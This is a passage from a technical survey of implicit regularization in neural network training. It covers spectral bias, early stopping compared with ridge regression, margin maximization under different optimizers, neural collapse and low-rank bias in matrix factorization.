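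Other methods change the kernel. Fourier features replace the input with sines and cosines of it at chosen frequencies, and *Fourier Feature Pyramids for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) uses them to control the eigenvalue at each frequency. *Operator-informed initialization for Fourier features physics-informed neural networks* (2026) adapts the initialization to the differential equation being solved, so that different frequencies converge at more similar rates. *Frequency Shift Physics-Informed Extreme Learning Machine for Solving High-Frequency Partial Differential Equations* (2026) argues, however, that Fourier features and periodic activation functions add settings that need careful tuning and may not generalize to other kinds of problem.

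Removing the bias can also slow the fit at low frequencies. *A Systematic Benchmark of Physics-Informed Neural Network Architectures* (2026) compared methods on equations for how ions move in an electric field. Standard networks had errors about ten times as large in the electric potential, the high-frequency part of the problem, as in the ion concentrations. Six alternatives brought the two errors to a similar size, but none had the lowest total error after 100,000 epochs. The paper's explanation is that they converged more slowly on the low-frequency background. If so, longer training might reverse the ranking.

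The bias is useful when the right answer is smooth. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, used small networks to compute correlation functions in conformal field theory, which describes systems such as magnets at a phase transition. They gave each network a symmetry equation, the behaviour near one endpoint and the function's value at a single point. Infinitely many functions satisfy these conditions, but the networks came within a few percent of the known physical answers. ReLU networks did worse than networks with smooth activation functions. Polynomials with an explicit penalty on high-order terms also worked, but the right penalty strength varied between cases and was hard to choose without knowing the answer.

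### Early stopping as a filter

Spectral bias gives a reason to stop training early when label noise varies rapidly from one input to the next. Rahaman and colleagues added a wave to the labels of two MNIST digit classes. With a high-frequency wave, validation loss fell while the network was fitting the true labels, then rose as it fitted the wave. The amplitude of this wave hardly affected the best validation loss. A low-frequency wave did more harm, because the network fitted it early, along with the true labels. Early stopping thus keeps out only the noise that a network would learn late, and it also keeps out any signal that the network would learn late.

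In the kernel regime, and in linear regression, the effect has an exact formula. If the predictions start at zero, the initial error is the whole target, and after t steps training has fitted the fraction

1 − (1 − ηλ)^t

of each component. Ridge regression, which penalizes the squared length of the weights, instead fits the fraction

λ/(λ + μ),

where μ is the strength of the penalty. The two behave similarly when μ = 1/(ηt). With η = 0.5 and 20 steps, this gives μ = 0.1:

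| Eigenvalue λ | Fitted after 20 steps | Fitted by ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9999% | 90.9% |
| 0.1 | 64.2% | 50.0% |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

No choice of μ makes the two columns agree for all eigenvalues. But Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that gradient descent at step t exactly minimizes a loss with a different penalty in each direction, λ/((1 − ηλ)^(−t) − 1). After the 20 steps in the table, the penalty is about 0.095 for λ = 0.01 and a millionth for λ = 1. Both penalties shrink to zero as training continues. Rudoler and colleagues used this case to test their method for estimating hidden penalties because the correct penalties are already known from theory.

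Ali and colleagues also compared the two methods' risk, the expected squared distance between the estimated and true weights. For any inputs, any true weights and any t, gradient flow stopped at time t has at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge regression with μ = 1/t. The proof compares the filters one direction at a time. With x = λt, gradient flow leaves a fraction e^(−x) of the signal unfitted, which is never more than ridge's 1/(1 + x). It fits a fraction 1 − e^(−x) of the noise, at most 1.2985 times ridge's x/(1 + x). The risk depends on the squares of these fractions, and 1.2985² is about 1.69.

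If the true weights have no preferred direction on average and both methods use their best settings, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, it was 1.0036.

### Where the equivalence fails

For prediction error on new inputs, Ali and colleagues proved the factor of 1.69 only as an average over true weights with no preferred direction. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, but needed stronger assumptions about the inputs. They showed that for every ridge penalty, there is a stopping time at which gradient descent's error is at most a constant factor larger than ridge regression's, although the constant may exceed 1.69.

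The reverse does not hold. In one class of problems, the eigenvalues fall as 1/i² and the target lies mostly along directions with large eigenvalues. On these problems, the error of gradient descent falls at least as fast as n^(−8/9) with n examples, while ridge regression can't guarantee better than n^(−4/5), even with the best penalty. Ridge regression does worse because it leaves part of the strongest component unfitted, 9 percent in the first row of the table. A smaller penalty would fit more of it, but would also let in more noise from the weak components.

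But when the true weights have no preferred direction, ridge regression with the right penalty is optimal. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) shows that early stopping matches it only in degenerate cases.

SGD has a different filter. Wu and colleagues study a version that uses each example once, and they construct a problem with one strong direction and at least n² very weak ones. On this problem, the error of gradient descent falls no faster than n^(−0.2), whatever the stopping time, while the error of SGD falls almost as fast as 1/n. But when the eigenvalues decay quickly and smoothly, as in a power law steeper than 1/i, the error of gradient descent is at most a constant factor larger than that of SGD.

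The choice of loss matters even more. Classification usually uses the logistic loss. On data that a linear model can separate perfectly, this loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so gradient descent never converges to a finite solution. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved that with suitable early stopping, the model's excess logistic loss on new data goes to zero as the number of examples grows. If training continues indefinitely, the loss on new data grows without bound because the model becomes increasingly confident in its mistakes. The early-stopped model needs polynomially many examples to classify nearly as well as possible, while any interpolating model needs exponentially many. The early-stopped weights also stay close to an explicitly penalized solution, but with further training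 their direction approaches that of the largest-margin solution.

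## Large margins and the geometry of the last layer

When a linear model can separate the classes, the logistic loss has no minimum and the weights never stop growing. Label the two classes y = +1 and y = −1, and let the model predict the sign of w · x. The loss on one example is

log(1 + e^(−y w·x)),

where y w·x is the example's score. If w classifies every training example correctly, then 2w has a lower loss but makes the same predictions, which depend only on the direction of w.

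### Why the closest examples decide

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) derives the limit of that direction. Once the scores are large, the loss on each example is close to e^(−score), and each example contributes to the weight update in proportion to its loss. Suppose the current direction gives one example twice the score of another, with input vectors of equal length. The lower-scoring example contributes about 150 times as much as the other when the scores are 5 and 10, and about 485 million times as much when they are 20 and 40.

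The gradient thus comes to consist almost entirely of the lowest-scoring examples. Since the weights grow without limit by adding such gradients, their direction becomes a weighted sum of these examples, with no negative coefficients. That condition identifies the maximum-margin separator, the direction with the largest value of

margin = min over i of yᵢ w·xᵢ / ‖w‖.

The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. The support vector machine, a classical method, computes the same maximum-margin separator by solving an explicit optimization problem.

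A single example of length 1 shows how slowly this happens. Its score s rises by about η e^(−s) at each step, so e^s rises by about η, and s is roughly log(ηt) after t steps. In general, Soudry and colleagues prove that

w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder,

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded, so the error in the direction shrinks as 1/log t, while the loss falls as 1/t. Halving the error in the direction means squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion.

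Unlike in linear regression, the starting point doesn't affect the direction the weights converge to. If the training example is (1, 2) and the weights start at (4, −2), the starting point stays in the weights, but the part along (1, 2) eventually dwarfs it. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that any constant step size also leads to the same direction, at the same 1/log t rate.

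Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that the result fails for losses with much heavier tails than the exponential, because distant examples then still contribute noticeably to the gradient. They also showed that, for the exponential loss, increasing the step size to compensate for the vanishing gradient improves the convergence rate to log(t)/√t.

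### From linear models to deep networks

In a homogeneous network of order L, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. A ReLU network without bias terms has this property, with L equal to the number of layers. One can therefore define a normalized margin for the network f with weights θ,

min over i of yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) / ‖θ‖^L,

which depends only on the direction of θ.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, start from a moment when the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, under gradient flow, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases, and its difference from the true one vanishes. Any direction that the weights approach again and again is a stationary point of the problem

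minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

A stationary point of a constrained optimization problem, also called a KKT point (for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker), satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. These conditions are the counterpart of a zero gradient in an unconstrained problem.

This left open whether the direction converges. Lyu and Li describe a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that it does converge in homogeneous networks built from common layers such as ReLU, convolution and max-pooling, because the path traced by θ/‖θ‖ has finite length. Neither theorem requires a wide network or a particular initialization, so both apply in the rich regime, where the kernel account of training no longer holds.

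Training often doesn't find the largest margin. For instance, suppose a network with two hidden ReLU units and no biases is trained on two examples labelled +1, at (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼). One unit starts pointing up, along (0, 1), with a positive output weight, and the other starts pointing down. The downward unit outputs zero on both examples, so it receives no gradient and never changes. The upward unit must therefore fit both examples alone, and giving each a score of 1 takes a squared weight norm of 8. With one unit for each example, about 3.9 would be enough. The limit of training isn't even a local optimum, because a small contribution from the idle unit would already allow a smaller norm.

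Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, proved that such failures can occur with positive probability from a random start. Their guarantees vary with the architecture:

| Network | Guarantee for the limiting direction |
|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected, any depth | Global optimum |
| ReLU, two layers | None, not even a local optimum |
| ReLU, two layers, no shared weights, every hidden unit has nonzero input on every example | Local optimum, perhaps not global |
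| The same, but with shared weights, as in a convolution | None |
| The same, without shared weights but with more layers | None |

Infinitely wide two-layer networks allow stronger statements, about the margin among functions rather than weights.

Bias terms and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, break homogeneity. For example, if the output is w₁w₂x + w₁x, doubling the weights multiplies the first term by four and the second by two. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the theory to networks whose departure from homogeneity grows more slowly than the leading term. They proved that once the loss is small enough relative to this departure, the margin rises almost steadily and the direction of the weights converges. If the gradients are also regular enough, the limit is a stationary point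 of the margin problem for the leading term alone, which is w₁w₂x in this example.

Their theorem covers residual networks without batch normalization, and smooth activation functions such as GELU. It excludes normalization layers and softmax attention, whose outputs stay bounded, so it doesn't cover standard transformers. Deep networks also approach the limit slowly, because the weight norm grows as (log t)^(1/M), where M is the order of the leading term. For the 50-layer residual network, M is 50, so going from a million steps to a trillion would increase the weight norm by only about 1.4 percent.

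Lyu and Li measured the margin of convolutional networks on MNIST. At a constant learning rate, the normalized margin kept rising after the network had fitted the data, but it was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, but by then the training loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far past the point where ordinary training stops.

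### The optimizer sets the norm

So far, the margin has been normalized by the Euclidean norm because gradient descent is steepest descent in that norm. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that for steepest descent in any other norm, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the maximum margin in that norm, provided the steps are small enough. With the squared loss, they found that steepest descent follows no such rule.

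Suppose the only training example is (1, 2), with label +1. Gradient descent adds multiples of (1, 2) and tends to that direction. Sign descent moves both weights equally and tends to (1, 1). Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope, tends to (0, 1). Each direction has the largest margin in one column:

| Method | Direction | Margin, Euclidean norm | Margin, largest entry | Margin, sum of absolute values |
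|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | **2.24** | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 2.12 | **3** | 1.5 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | **2** |

The methods can classify the same new input differently. Sign descent gives (3, −2) a score of 1 and assigns it to the positive class, while gradient descent gives it −1. AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers, also uses coordinate descent, and that method's bias toward weights with a small sum of absolute values helps explain why boosting generalizes. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Vardi and Kempe, 2024) extended the general rule to homogeneous networks, again with stationary points in place of optima.

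Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. When gradients change slowly, this ratio is close to the gradient's sign. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved that Adam on the full training set maximizes, in the limit, the same margin as sign descent, which is the margin divided by the largest absolute entry of the weight vector. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, showed that Adam can maximize a different margin when it processes one example at a time, because the denominator then accumulates the squares of the individual gradients rather than the square of their sum.

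The difference is clearest when all the entries within an example have the same absolute value, as in (2, 2, 2, −2). The denominator is then nearly the same for every weight, so Adam no longer rescales the weights relative to one another. Baek and colleagues proved that per-sample Adam converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction on such data. With ten random points in 50 dimensions, it reached neither maximum-margin direction but ended closer to the Euclidean one. In general, the norm whose margin it maximizes depends on the data. Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, still maximizes its usual margin at any batch size if the momentum is strong enough.

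Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, found that momentum plays a similar role across a family of optimizers. Normalized steepest descent on small batches can fail to classify the training data correctly without momentum. Adding momentum brings the method to within some gap of the maximum margin, and this gap shrinks as the batches grow or the momentum approaches 1. Correcting each batch's gradient with a periodically recomputed full gradient removes the gap at any batch size but slows convergence.

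Muon, a recent optimizer for language models, updates each weight matrix as a whole. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors along different directions, and Muon replaces all the nonzero singular values of the gradient with 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that Muon tends toward stationary points of the problem of maximizing the margin when weights are measured in this norm. They proved the same for Adam when weights are measured by their largest absolute entry. Both results assume smooth activation functions, decreasing step sizes and weights that converge in direction with a positive margin.

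They also trained two-layer networks to tell odd from even digits on 2,048 MNIST images, to a loss of 10⁻⁸. Normalized gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin and Muon the largest spectral margin. Signum reached the largest max-norm margin, which is based on the largest entry, and Adam came second. The pattern also held for ordinary ReLU networks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

In practice, Muon only approximates this replacement. It divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm (the Euclidean length of all its entries) plus a small constant ε, then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that on separable data this version tends to the Frobenius maximum margin, as gradient descent does. When the gradient becomes much smaller than ε, the division leaves a matrix close to zero, which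 the polynomial multiplies by a constant, so every update is proportional to the gradient.

In one example, the input is a 2×2 matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal. Gradient descent ends with the two diagonal weights in the ratio 2, and exact Muon ends with the ratio 1. With practical Muon, the ratio eventually approaches 2. If ε is set to zero, five polynomial steps give a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, so the smaller input entry gets the larger weight and neither margin is maximized. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu recover the spectral margin by using a different polynomial and letting the number of steps grow with log t.

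Their theorem concerns linear models trained on the full dataset, and the default ε is 10⁻⁷. A training run that stops while its gradients are far larger than ε never reaches the point where Muon behaves like gradient descent. Adam has the same complication because it also includes a small constant to avoid division by zero. Earlier work that kept this constant in the analysis found a bias toward the Euclidean margin, while Gronich and Vardi leave it out because it is negligible in typical training. But the direction converges at a rate of only 1/log t, so a run that stops while the constant is still negligible may also be far from any limiting direction.

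### Neural collapse

With more than two classes, the last layer has a weight vector w_k for each class and gives class k the score w_k · h, where the feature vector h is the output of the layer before. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, continued to train image classifiers after the training error had reached zero. They observed four trends, which they named neural collapse:

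1. The feature vectors of all training examples in a class converge to the class mean.
2. Measured from their overall average, the class means approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
3. Each class's weight vector lines up with its class mean.
4. The network comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest to the feature vector.

If every pair of K unit vectors has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This can't be negative, so c is at least −1/(K − 1). The widest possible angle is therefore 120 degrees for three classes, about 96 for ten, and barely more than 90 for a thousand.

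Papyan and colleagues tracked the spread of features within classes relative to the spread between class means, and the gap between the cosines and −1/(K − 1). Across three architectures and seven datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both quantities generally kept shrinking after the networks had fitted the training data. They used weight decay, so the experiments do not separate an implicit bias from the effect of weight decay.

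Collapse is nevertheless what the margin problem predicts if the earlier layers can send each training example anywhere. This assumption, the unconstrained features model, treats the feature vectors themselves as adjustable parameters. With n examples in each class, the problem is to minimize

Σ ‖w_k‖² + Σ ‖h_{k,i}‖²

subject to (w_k − w_j) · h_{k,i} ≥ 1 for every example i of class k and every other class j. Subtracting the average weight vector from every w_k shortens the weights without changing any difference between scores, so the best weights average to zero. Adding up the conditions on one example then gives

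w_k · h_{k,i} ≥ (K − 1)/K.

Since a² + b² ≥ 2ab, the total is at least 2√n(K − 1). It reaches this bound only if all the conditions hold with equality and every example in class k has the same feature vector, w_k/√n, which points in the same direction as the class's weight vector. The equalities also give w_k · w_k = √n(K − 1)/K and w_j · w_k = −√n/K for j ≠ k, so the cosine between any two classes' weight vectors is −1/(K − 1). Since all the weight vectors have the same length, the class with the highest score is the one whose mean feature vector is nearest to the example's.

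This model is homogeneous of order 2, so gradient flow on the cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss for several classes) converges to stationary points of the same problem even without weight decay. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021) proved this in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*. The symmetry depends on each class having the same number of examples. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) showed in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* that when class sizes are very unequal, the weight vectors of the rare classes merge, so the model can't tell those classes apart.

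Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) studied the case where several nonlinear layers with weight decay follow the free features. In *Neural Collapse vs. Low-Rank Bias*, they found that collapse in every layer is no longer optimal, except with two layers or two classes, because solutions of lower rank have a lower regularized loss. Garrod and Keating (2024) extended the result to cross-entropy in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*. They argue that collapse still appears in practice because it is more common in the loss landscape than the alternatives.

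In *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025), Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli drop the assumption of free features and start from actual inputs. They prove that the global optima of residual networks and transformers with layer normalization and weight decay are approximately collapsed, and that the approximation improves with depth. Residual architectures differ from plain ones in this respect, probably because a residual layer with zero weights passes its input on unchanged, whereas a plain layer needs large weights to do so. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches these optima.

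### Do margin and collapse explain test accuracy?

Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without explicit regularization:

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 10.4% | 0.55 |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 11.1% | 0.77 |
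| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

They use the run to illustrate why training past zero error can help. Validation error fell by 3.5 percentage points, but 3.3 of those came by epoch 400, when the network still misclassified a few training images. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, when the network classified every training image correctly, validation error fell by only 0.02 points. The late growth of the margin can therefore explain very little of this network's accuracy.

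Validation loss more than doubled over the same run, as expected when a model grows more confident in its remaining mistakes. For linear models, Soudry and colleagues show that this loss grows roughly as log t. They conclude that one should use validation error instead to decide when to stop training, which is reasonable if only the predicted class matters.

For linear models, standard bounds on test error guarantee good predictions when the margin is large, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes. But the theorems on training guarantee at most the largest margin that the data allow, which may be small. They also apply to random labels, where a network's margin can grow indefinitely while its test accuracy stays at chance. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, found that margins on CIFAR-10, divided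 by a measure based on the norms of the layers, were much smaller with random labels than with true ones. The size of the margin is therefore informative about generalization, but it reflects the data as well as the bias of training, and a large margin can rest on a spurious feature.

Margin may have more to do with robustness. Lyu and Li found that longer training increased the size of the perturbation needed to change the network's answer, on both training and test images.

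The same objection from random labels applies to collapse, since the derivation that treats features as free variables never uses the inputs. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) found in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* that sufficiently wide networks collapsed even when trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Papyan and colleagues had reported that test accuracy improved as collapse progressed in most of their experiments, but longer training could have caused both. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that features often collapsed on the training set but not on test data. In some of their experiments, longer training also made the last-layer features less useful for a new task.

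## Low rank, and whether any norm describes the bias

In linear regression and linear classification, a norm identifies the solution that gradient descent approaches. Neyshabur and colleagues hoped that some norm would do the same for neural networks. Theorists tested this on products of matrices, the simplest models with several layers of weights, and found that low rank described the solutions in these models better than any norm did.

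### Matrix completion as a model of a deep network

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. A matrix of rank 1 is a column multiplied by a row, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r such products. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values.

Matrix completion means filling in a table from some of its entries, for example predicting how viewers would rate films they haven't seen. The known entries serve as training data and the missing ones as the test. The missing entries could be anything without further assumptions, but assuming low rank restricts what they can be, given the known ones. A 100 × 100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but 975 numbers are enough to specify one of rank 5. Minimizing rank is computationally hard in the worst case, so a standard method picks the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that match the known entries. Given enough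 entries and some technical conditions, this recovers a low-rank matrix exactly.

Gradient descent on the entries themselves would leave the missing ones at their starting values, because the loss doesn't depend on them. The outcome changes if the matrix is a product,

W = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁,

and gradient descent adjusts the factors. This product is a neural network with L layers and no nonlinearity. An input with a 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere produces column j of W, so each known entry is a training label for one output. With full-sized factors, the product can equal any matrix. Depth therefore doesn't change which functions the network can represent, only how training moves among them.

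### The nuclear-norm conjecture

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, studied symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues, written as UUᵀ. In one experiment, they tried to recover a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 random weighted sums of its entries. A symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 free entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the sums. Gradient descent on a 50 × 50 U still came close to the original matrix if it started near zero and took small steps, and the nuclear norm of its solution was close to the minimum. They conjectured that as the step size and the starting point shrink to zero, gradient descent reaches the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit.

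They proved this for measurements that commute. Each measurement is the inner product of the unknown matrix with a known matrix Aᵢ, and the measurements commute when AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ for every pair. The Aᵢ then share a set of eigenvectors. If training starts from a small multiple of the identity matrix, UUᵀ keeps those eigenvectors and only its eigenvalues change. Each eigenvalue is the square of a parameter, so the problem reduces to the regression on squared parameters that led to the solution (0, 2.5) in the toy equation. Descent minimizes the sum of the eigenvalues, which is the nuclear norm when none are negative.

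The measurements in matrix completion usually don't commute. For example, those for entries (1, 2) and (2, 3) of a symmetric matrix don't. Small steps along two such measurements can combine to move the matrix in a direction that neither would produce alone, so the proof no longer works.

### Why depth widens the gaps between singular values

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived how each singular value σ of the product changes under gradient flow:

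dσ/dt = L · σ^(2 − 2/L) · g,

where g is the rate at which the loss falls as σ grows. The equation assumes a balanced start, meaning that W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ for neighbouring layers. Small random weights satisfy this approximately.

The power of σ is easiest to see when every layer is a single number w, so that σ = w^L. The other L − 1 weights multiply the effect of each weight on the product, so each weight changes at rate w^(L−1) · g. The product changes L · w^(L−1) times as fast as each weight, so σ changes at rate L · w^(2L−2) · g, which matches the formula above. At depth 1 this rate doesn't depend on σ, at depth 2 it is proportional to σ, and at greater depths it falls faster than that as σ approaches zero.

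Suppose two singular values start at 0.001, and g is always twice as large for one as for the other. When the faster one reaches 1, the slower one has reached:

| Depth | Speed proportional to | Slower singular value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | 0.50 |
| 2 | σ | 0.032 |
| 3 | σ^1.33 | 0.0060 |
| 4 | σ^1.5 | 0.0038 |

At depth 3, the slower singular value could never exceed 0.008, however large the other became. In a real problem, g shrinks for a component once the network has fitted it, and the small singular values then grow if fitting the data still requires them. If the large ones already fit the data, training stops and leaves the others near zero.

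Arora and colleagues tested this on random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. When they revealed few entries, factorizations of depth 3 and 4 recovered the matrix much more accurately than depth 2. Smaller initial weights made depth 2 more accurate but didn't change the accuracy of the deeper factorizations. When they revealed many entries, all depths found the right matrix, which also had the smallest nuclear norm of any matrix that fit those entries.

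Only the experiments with few entries can therefore separate the two explanations. In those experiments, the factorizations, especially the deeper ones, had a higher nuclear norm than necessary and a lower effective rank. Effective rank is a continuous version of rank: the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after dividing them by their sum. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k.

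Arora and colleagues also extended the 2017 proof for commuting measurements to every depth, showing that gradient descent still minimizes the nuclear norm in that special case. Since depth clearly mattered in the experiments, they suspected that the special case was misleading and that no norm would describe the bias in general.

### A missing entry that grows without limit

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, confirmed this suspicion with a 2 × 2 matrix. Its off-diagonal entries are 1, its lower-right entry is 0, and its upper-left entry x is missing. The singular values of a perfect fit multiply to 1 and add up to √(x² + 4):

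| Missing entry x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, and every norm grows without limit as |x| does. Effective rank is highest at x = 0 and falls towards 1 as |x| grows. A bias towards a small norm would therefore keep x bounded, while a bias towards low rank would make |x| grow.

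The determinant of the starting product decides what happens. For a perfect fit, the determinant is x · 0 − 1 · 1 = −1. Under gradient flow from a balanced start with at least two layers, the determinant can't change sign, because a singular value slows to a halt as it approaches zero. If the determinant starts positive, it stays positive, so

w₁₁w₂₂ > w₁₂w₂₁.

As the loss goes to zero, the right-hand side approaches 1 and w₂₂ approaches 0, so w₁₁ must go to infinity. For instance, if the off-diagonal entries equal 1 and w₂₂ is 0.01, the missing entry w₁₁ must exceed 100. All norms then go to infinity, and the effective rank falls towards 1.

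Under common random initializations, the determinant starts positive with probability ½. Shrinking the initial weights doesn't change its sign, so the effect persists however small they are. The theorem doesn't cover initializations with a negative determinant. It also assumes that the loss reaches zero. Razin and Cohen proved this for two layers initialized at a multiple of the identity and observed it in experiments with other initializations. When the starting weights were only roughly balanced, the missing entry still grew as the loss fell, although the effect weakened at some point in each run.

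The result doesn't depend on the lower-right entry being exactly 0. If it is 0.01, the smallest possible nuclear norm is still 2, but a run that starts with a positive determinant and fits the data must end with a missing entry of at least 100. The example also shows that a bias towards low rank doesn't guarantee sensible predictions, since an entry that grows without limit is a useless prediction.

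As originally stated, however, the nuclear-norm conjecture survived. It concerned symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues, and no such matrix has determinant −1.

### Greedy low-rank learning

*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) refuted the conjecture in its original form with a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix whose known entries are 1 at position (1, 3), 100 at positions (1, 4) and (2, 3), and their mirror images. In one matrix that fits, each entry (i, j) is the product of the ith and jth numbers in (1, 100, 1, 100). This matrix has rank 1, and its nuclear norm is the sum of the squares of those four numbers, 20,002. Another matrix that fits has rank 2, with 100 all along the diagonal, and its nuclear norm is only 400. Gradient flow goes to the rank-1 matrix from almost any start close enough to zero.

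It does so because training with a tiny start behaves like an algorithm that Li and colleagues call greedy low-rank learning:

1. Start from the zero matrix and find the direction in which adding a small rank-1 matrix lowers the loss fastest.
2. Add a tiny component in that direction and run gradient descent on matrices of rank 1 until it stops.
3. If a matrix of higher rank could still lower the loss, add another component in the best direction and continue with rank 2, then rank 3, and so on.

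In the 4 × 4 example, the first round already fits the data, so the algorithm never looks at matrices of rank 2.

Gradient flow approximates step 1 because the loss is almost linear near the zero matrix. Components of the matrix UUᵀ then grow exponentially, at rates proportional to numbers μ₁ > μ₂ > … that measure how steeply the loss falls in each direction. By the time the leading component has grown from its initial size α to about 1, the next has reached roughly α^(1 − μ₂/μ₁). With α = 10⁻⁶, this is 0.001 if μ₂ is half of μ₁, but 0.25 if μ₂ is 90 percent of μ₁. A depth-2 factorization may therefore need an extremely small initialization to separate similar components. For three or more layers, Li and colleagues proved, under further regularity conditions, that if a rank-1 solution exists and the first round finds it, the remaining error is at most proportional to α, whatever the ratio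 μ₂/μ₁.

If rank 1 isn't enough, training slows near the best matrix found so far, then leaves it along the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Researchers call this movement from plateau to plateau saddle-to-saddle training. The proof for these later rounds relies on conditions that Li and colleagues expect to hold in general but did not prove. In experiments on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with 30 percent of its entries known, gradient descent followed the greedy algorithm's path more closely when the initial weights were smaller.

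The stages are easiest to calculate when every entry is known. Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021) fitted a two-layer factorization to a 200 × 200 matrix with nonzero eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1 in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*. By Li and colleagues' formula, these eigenvalues reach half their final size at times of about 0.6, 1.1 and 4.6. Chou and colleagues measured effective rank differently, as the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value. This ratio starts at 200, drops to about 1, and then rises to plateaus near 1.5 and 1.6. They proved how long such plateaus last, which indicates when to stop training to get an approximation of a given rank. Only one matrix fits the data perfectly in this case, so the bias affects the intermediate matrices but not the final one.

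Gradient descent doesn't always minimize rank either. Suppose only the diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known, and both are 1. A matrix of four 1s fits them and has rank 1. But if training starts from a small multiple of the identity, the off-diagonal entries stay at zero and training ends at the identity matrix, which has rank 2. The two directions have equal rates, so the greedy algorithm has no single best direction. Arora and colleagues used larger matrices of this kind to rule out Schatten quasi-norms, which approximate rank more closely than the nuclear norm does. Low rank is therefore better understood as the usual result of a greedy search than as something training always minimizes.

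### A single ReLU neuron

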